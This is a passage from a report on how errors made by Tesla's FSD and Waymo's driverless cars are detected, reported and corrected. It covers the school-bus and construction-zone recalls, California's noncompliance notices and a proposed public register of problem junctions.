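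A rare case can then get lost among common ones. Suppose 100,000 interventions reach Tesla every day, and ten of them come from one turn lane that 100 cars use. If engineers sort the clips by type of manoeuvre, these ten are a tiny share of the lane errors. If they sort by place and divide by the number of passes, the ten stand out, because one car in ten needed correcting. It isn't known whether Tesla found the problem at Joppa this way or heard about it from the authorities.

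### From a diagnosis to a check on the road

If the map lacks the turn lane at Iron Mountain, as the owner suspected, adding it may fix the error. Engineers could check by replaying the recording with the lane added. If the software still went straight, they would need to retrain it on examples from many turn lanes and then check that the new version hadn't become worse at something else.

A replay is good evidence about the new software's first decision but weaker evidence about what happens next, unless engineers also simulate how other road users would react. If the new software stops where the old software kept going, the car behind in the recording still moves as it did that day.

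A corrected version takes time to reach the driver who reported the problem. Tesla began sending FSD version 15 to its Early Access Program on 21 November 2026, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, promised a wide release in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The release notes list general improvements, such as better detection of road signs, so a driver can't tell from them whether Tesla has dealt with a particular junction. Similarly, Tesla described its 2023 recall remedy as four changes in behaviour and didn't name any places.

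Tesla also claims in the notes that a new vision component improves the "critical intervention rate" 25-fold. This suggests that Tesla counts critical interventions, but it doesn't define them in the notes or identify the drives behind the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, the software could still perform just as badly at a particular junction. If drivers made 250 critical interventions a day, including ten at one junction, an update that eliminated the other 240 would reduce the total 25-fold without any improvement at that junction.

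Some drivers do get an answer. When an owner complained online that FSD often changed lanes at the last second to merge or turn, Musk quickly replied "Should be fixed in V15". He gave no test result to support this promise about a future release, and few owners can expect a reply from the chief executive. The Houston owner who complained about red lights reportedly got a test drive but no correction.

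### A car that remembers speed cameras

Version 15 of FSD lets a driver correct how the car responds to a particular speed camera, but not how it handles an intersection. The car can now slow down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster driving profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there. The driver can delete saved cameras from a list in the settings.

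A driver can make this fix without an engineer. The notes describe it as a memory in the individual car, so the driver of another car would presumably have to teach that car the same thing. The notes describe nothing similar for intersections.

An intersection memory would be harder to design. Cancelling a slowdown shows exactly what the driver wants, but braking at a traffic light doesn't show what the car should have done instead. A driver who brakes twice at the same green light may have been making way for an ambulance on both occasions. If the car learned to stop at every green light there, the correction would create a new danger.

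A safer version would record only where caution is needed. After two interventions at one junction, the car could suggest another route or warn the driver on the next approach, giving them time to move a foot over the brake. Tesla could also look for junctions that several cars had saved and investigate them.

Another change in version 15 might have a similar effect by accident. Its navigation learns from the routes that drivers prefer, at first only for the start and end of a trip. If many owners avoid an awkward junction, the software may learn to avoid it too. That would reduce errors there without anyone diagnosing them, and a car that still had to use the junction would handle it no better.

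### Which channels work, and for whom?

Driving software has some channels for correcting errors. Tesla checked newer software against the recording of the pedestrian, reportedly acted on the errors at Joppa, and trained on Chuck Cook's left turn in Jacksonville. But most drivers and residents have no way to start a correction themselves and follow it to a result.

| Channel | Who can start it | Speed in known cases | What becomes public |
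|---|---|---|---|
| Company recordings | The company, with FSD drivers contributing through interventions | Waymo took 56 days from its first known school-bus error of 2025 to a finished update | Often nothing, unless a recall follows |
| Complaint to NHTSA | Vehicle owners | No deadline for a correction; the red-light investigation of FSD had no public outcome after a year | The complaint, often without the location |
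| Crash report | The company | Tesla filed some reports months late | The report, with key fields redacted in Tesla's case |
| Recall | The manufacturer, sometimes at NHTSA's request | In 2023, Tesla agreed 13 days after NHTSA raised its concerns | The defect and the remedy, but rarely test results |
| Police notice in California | Police officers, for driverless cars only | The state receives it within days, but no deadline applies to the correction | The rule on notices does not require publication |
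| Contact by a city or school district | Public authorities | NHTSA wrote to Waymo 13 days after a letter from Austin's school district | Whatever the authority releases |

The company's own recordings are potentially the fastest source because nobody has to fill in a form, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check. The federal channels produce a better public record, but they usually deal with a type of behaviour across a fleet. An owner who reports an error at one turn lane to NHTSA may help establish a pattern without learning what happened at that lane.

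A few complaints can be enough to prompt regulators to act if they are specific. In October 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a Ford recall had fixed frozen rear-camera images, citing five owner complaints and failures that Ford had reported. But this was two years after Ford filed the recall, in September 2024.

Publicity can also start an investigation. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first inquiry into Waymo's behaviour near school buses, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Residents sometimes call 911 instead, but dispatchers can't change the software, even if they can clear a blocked street. A California State Assembly paper describes 911 calls in San Francisco about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. The county's transportation authority collected these calls in a January 2023 letter to a state regulator. The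 paper says the reported incidents are probably only a fraction of the total.

### Waymo's school-bus errors

Waymo owns its cars, records their driving and can update all of them, but this control was not enough to make a correction last for the school-bus errors that led to its December 2025 recall. Drivers must wait while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed and then set off too early.

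In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the behaviour to a software update released on 20 August 2025. The update improved how its cars predicted what other road users would do, but it also caused some cars to wrongly classify themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The existing features for keeping out of such vehicles' way, which engineers had not changed, then made the cars move.

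Waymo distributed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known error on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. The company found this error through its own monitoring, not through a police citation. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and identified the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

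Up to this point, the reporting channel had worked reasonably well, since Waymo had compared rates over time, found a cause, tested a change and installed it everywhere. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses. By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy date.

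The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, though it did not end them. The faulty release was in use for about nine weeks, and there were roughly 40 weeks of school between the remedy and the query. At a constant weekly rate, more than 80% of the incidents would have come after the remedy. Suppose NHTSA had 100 incidents, 60 of them after the remedy. The rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.5 a week, a drop of about two-thirds. NHTSA's statement gives no exact figures, so the true change could be larger or smaller, and growth in Waymo's fleet also affects it.

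### The right question and the wrong answer

A later case shows that the same visible error can recur with a different cause. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car queried remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

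To someone on the bus, this would have looked just like the recalled behaviour, because the car stopped and then set off too early. But here the software had sent a reasonable query to a human agent, who answered it wrongly. Correcting how the software determined whether it was blocking a bus could not prevent the agent's mistake. Waymo would have needed to give the agent a clearer view, get a second opinion, or require the car to stay stopped as long as it detected an extended stop arm.

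Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which makes the Waymo car's behaviour seem less unusual, but it was still an error. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses. That comparison helps to judge how dangerous the behaviour is, but a company that knows the cause of an error can fix it whether or not people make the same error.

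Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, especially if the fleet met more buses in that time. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to see or film the car. The bus in the January case had cameras for catching passing vehicles, and a violation near a bus without them may go unrecorded.

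On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the district while pupils were getting on and off buses, until Waymo had completed its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, passed the request on to Waymo and asked whether it would comply, whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned a recall.

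According to the district, Waymo refused to stop. When asked about the federal investigation, the company cited its lower rate of injury crashes. That rate is relevant to whether its cars should operate in Austin at all, but it doesn't settle whether they should have avoided school buses for a few weeks. The district's request would have removed the cars during some of their busiest hours, but Waymo could have offered a smaller restriction, such as keeping them off streets with bus stops at those times.

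### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar setback on freeways. In the Phoenix area, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall summary in *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) says Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to detect and avoid such zones. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

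Rivers reports from the documents for recall 26E086 that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. The new incidents may have had a cause that the June update did not address. A car can recognise a construction zone and still enter it if its planning software treats something else as the greater danger.

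Three Waymo robotaxis entered construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It was still working on a permanent fix when it announced the recall, The Straits Times reported.

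An operator that controls its whole fleet can stop a dangerous kind of driving almost at once, which is harder for Tesla because other people own and drive the cars. But even an update installed in every car may not remove all the causes of the error, and later releases may undo the improvement.

### Local fixes first, general fixes later

A local fix is usually quicker to make and easier to check. If the map at Iron Mountain lacks a turn lane, an editor can add it and a driver can test the result the same day. The change is also unlikely to make the car drive worse in another town. But it does not correct other junctions where the map lacks a lane, and it can become an error itself if the city repaints the road.

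A general fix can correct hundreds of places at once, including places where nobody has reported an error. It takes longer than correcting a single place, and a side effect can appear in just as many places. The school-bus errors of 2025 came from a general change to prediction, not from a fault in the map of any street.

Companies can combine temporary measures with a permanent fix. After one of its cars drove onto a flooded road, Waymo restricted its service in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), all affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April. The changes reduced the danger before the software could judge deep water.

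Temporarily keeping cars away from a junction may make the problem seem solved, because the cars no longer make errors there. The company may then move its engineers to other work, and it stops receiving recordings of the junction that could help with the diagnosis. Before lifting the restriction, the company should test the new software at the original site and at similar sites left out of the training, to check whether the fix works beyond the original junction.

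### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Before then, officers had nobody to cite, because traffic citations in the state go to a licensed driver. In September 2025, for example, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket.

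Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the notice must identify the alleged violation, the date, time and location, and the car's number plate. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has requested a priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can then demand sensor data, video and the software's commands to the brakes and steering.

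The notices, which news reports often call tickets, mainly serve to start a review. The DMV decides what the company must do, and it can restrict or suspend the company's permit if it can't correct the problem or keeps repeating it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, an engineering professor says the rules will force companies to improve, while a state senator expects little dramatic change in the short term.

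Only a police officer who observes a violation can issue a notice for it, but the same regulations let the DMV act on reports from the public. If the DMV receives a credible report, or finds one on a publicly accessible website, it can send the company a *Preliminary Information Notice*. The company may then have to identify every incident of the same type, with coordinates, dates, software versions and the steps it has taken. These are most of the facts an outsider would need to confirm a repeated identical error. The main missing fact is the number of cars that passed without trouble.

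None of this applies to FSD in a privately owned Tesla, because the regulations cover Levels 3 to 5 and exclude systems that need a human to monitor them. If FSD runs a red light in California, an officer can cite the driver, who is legally responsible. The citation may make that driver more careful, but it doesn't require anyone to tell Tesla where the error happened. The state therefore has a way to report errors by driverless cars, but reporting errors by the far more numerous supervised cars still depends on their owners and the manufacturer.

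### A public register of problem junctions

A public register could fill part of this gap. Each entry would give the junction, the manoeuvre, the number of cars that made the error, their software versions, the number of passes if known, and whether the company had confirmed a fix. Residents could see whether others had reported the same error, and drivers could take extra care at that junction. The road authority might find that its signs were causing errors by both people and software.

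Privacy is a serious objection to a public register of errors, because a time and a place can reveal where somebody was. California's driverless regulations already allow for this. When a car gets stuck, robotaxi companies must report the date and coordinates, but manufacturers of privately owned driverless cars can leave out the date, time, location and vehicle number. This protects owners but makes repeated problems at one junction impossible to find. A register could wait until several cars had made the same error before publishing an entry, and give the month instead of the exact time. Even that might identify someone on a quiet rural road, so more cars should be required there.

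A neighbour who dislikes robotaxis may exaggerate, and an honest owner may be mistaken, but false reports are easier to handle because the company can usually check its records. California's law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), offers a sensible model, under which a police notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe and the manufacturer is free to contest it. A register could likewise separate reported, confirmed and rejected errors. It should not rank junctions by complaints alone, since publicity affects the number of complaints.

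Companies may object that a register would reveal trade secrets, since a competitor could learn which layouts a system handles badly and perhaps how a new version had improved. This is a reason to keep raw sensor data, source code and detailed diagnoses confidential, but a poor reason to hide that cars repeatedly go straight from a turn-only lane on a public street, where anyone can film it. The regulator could receive the full record and publish only the short entry. Tesla has released the descriptions of its driverless crashes, which suggests that it can also disclose more about Level 2 errors.

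### Acknowledgements, return tests and temporary exclusions

A driver who reports an error should at least receive a reference number and a later message saying what happened. Even "could not reproduce", "map corrected" or "under investigation" would be more useful than silence. An automatic acknowledgement takes almost no effort, but giving an honest outcome takes more work because someone has to examine the report. A company that receives thousands of reports a day would need software to group those about the same place.

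For confirmed errors, the most valuable step would be to return to the location and test it again. Thirty passes at ten minutes each would take five hours and would probably reveal an error that still occurs one time in ten. If a company retested 1,000 confirmed locations for each of 12 releases a year, it would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 full-time drivers. The expense is real but manageable for a large carmaker. Simulations and records from customers' cars could reduce the amount of driving needed, and the company could test the most dangerous junctions first.

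An error that occurs once in 100 passes would often not appear in thirty. For such errors, the company could count both passes and interventions at the junction for several weeks after the update. The counts should come from comparable traffic. If drivers have started switching FSD off before the junction, the company must count those passes separately, or it will mistake their caution for an improvement.

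While a dangerous error remains unexplained, the company can keep its self-driving cars away from the junction. Waymo, for example, can reroute its cars. California's rules also let emergency officials mark an area for driverless fleets to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to send that instruction to its cars. The DMV can impose longer restrictions on an area, a type of road or certain hours, and lift them once the company shows how it has addressed the problem. The rule doesn't specifically require a test at the original site, but the DMV could ask for one.

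Temporary exclusion is harder with FSD. Tesla could route around the junction, but a driver may live next to it, and a long detour through streets with problems of their own would create a new risk. The software could instead ask the driver to take over well before the junction, since a handover in the middle of it would also create a new risk. An exclusion makes sense when the error could seriously hurt someone and a reasonable alternative exists. If the car only hesitates too long at a quiet stop sign, a warning and a prompt fix would probably be better.
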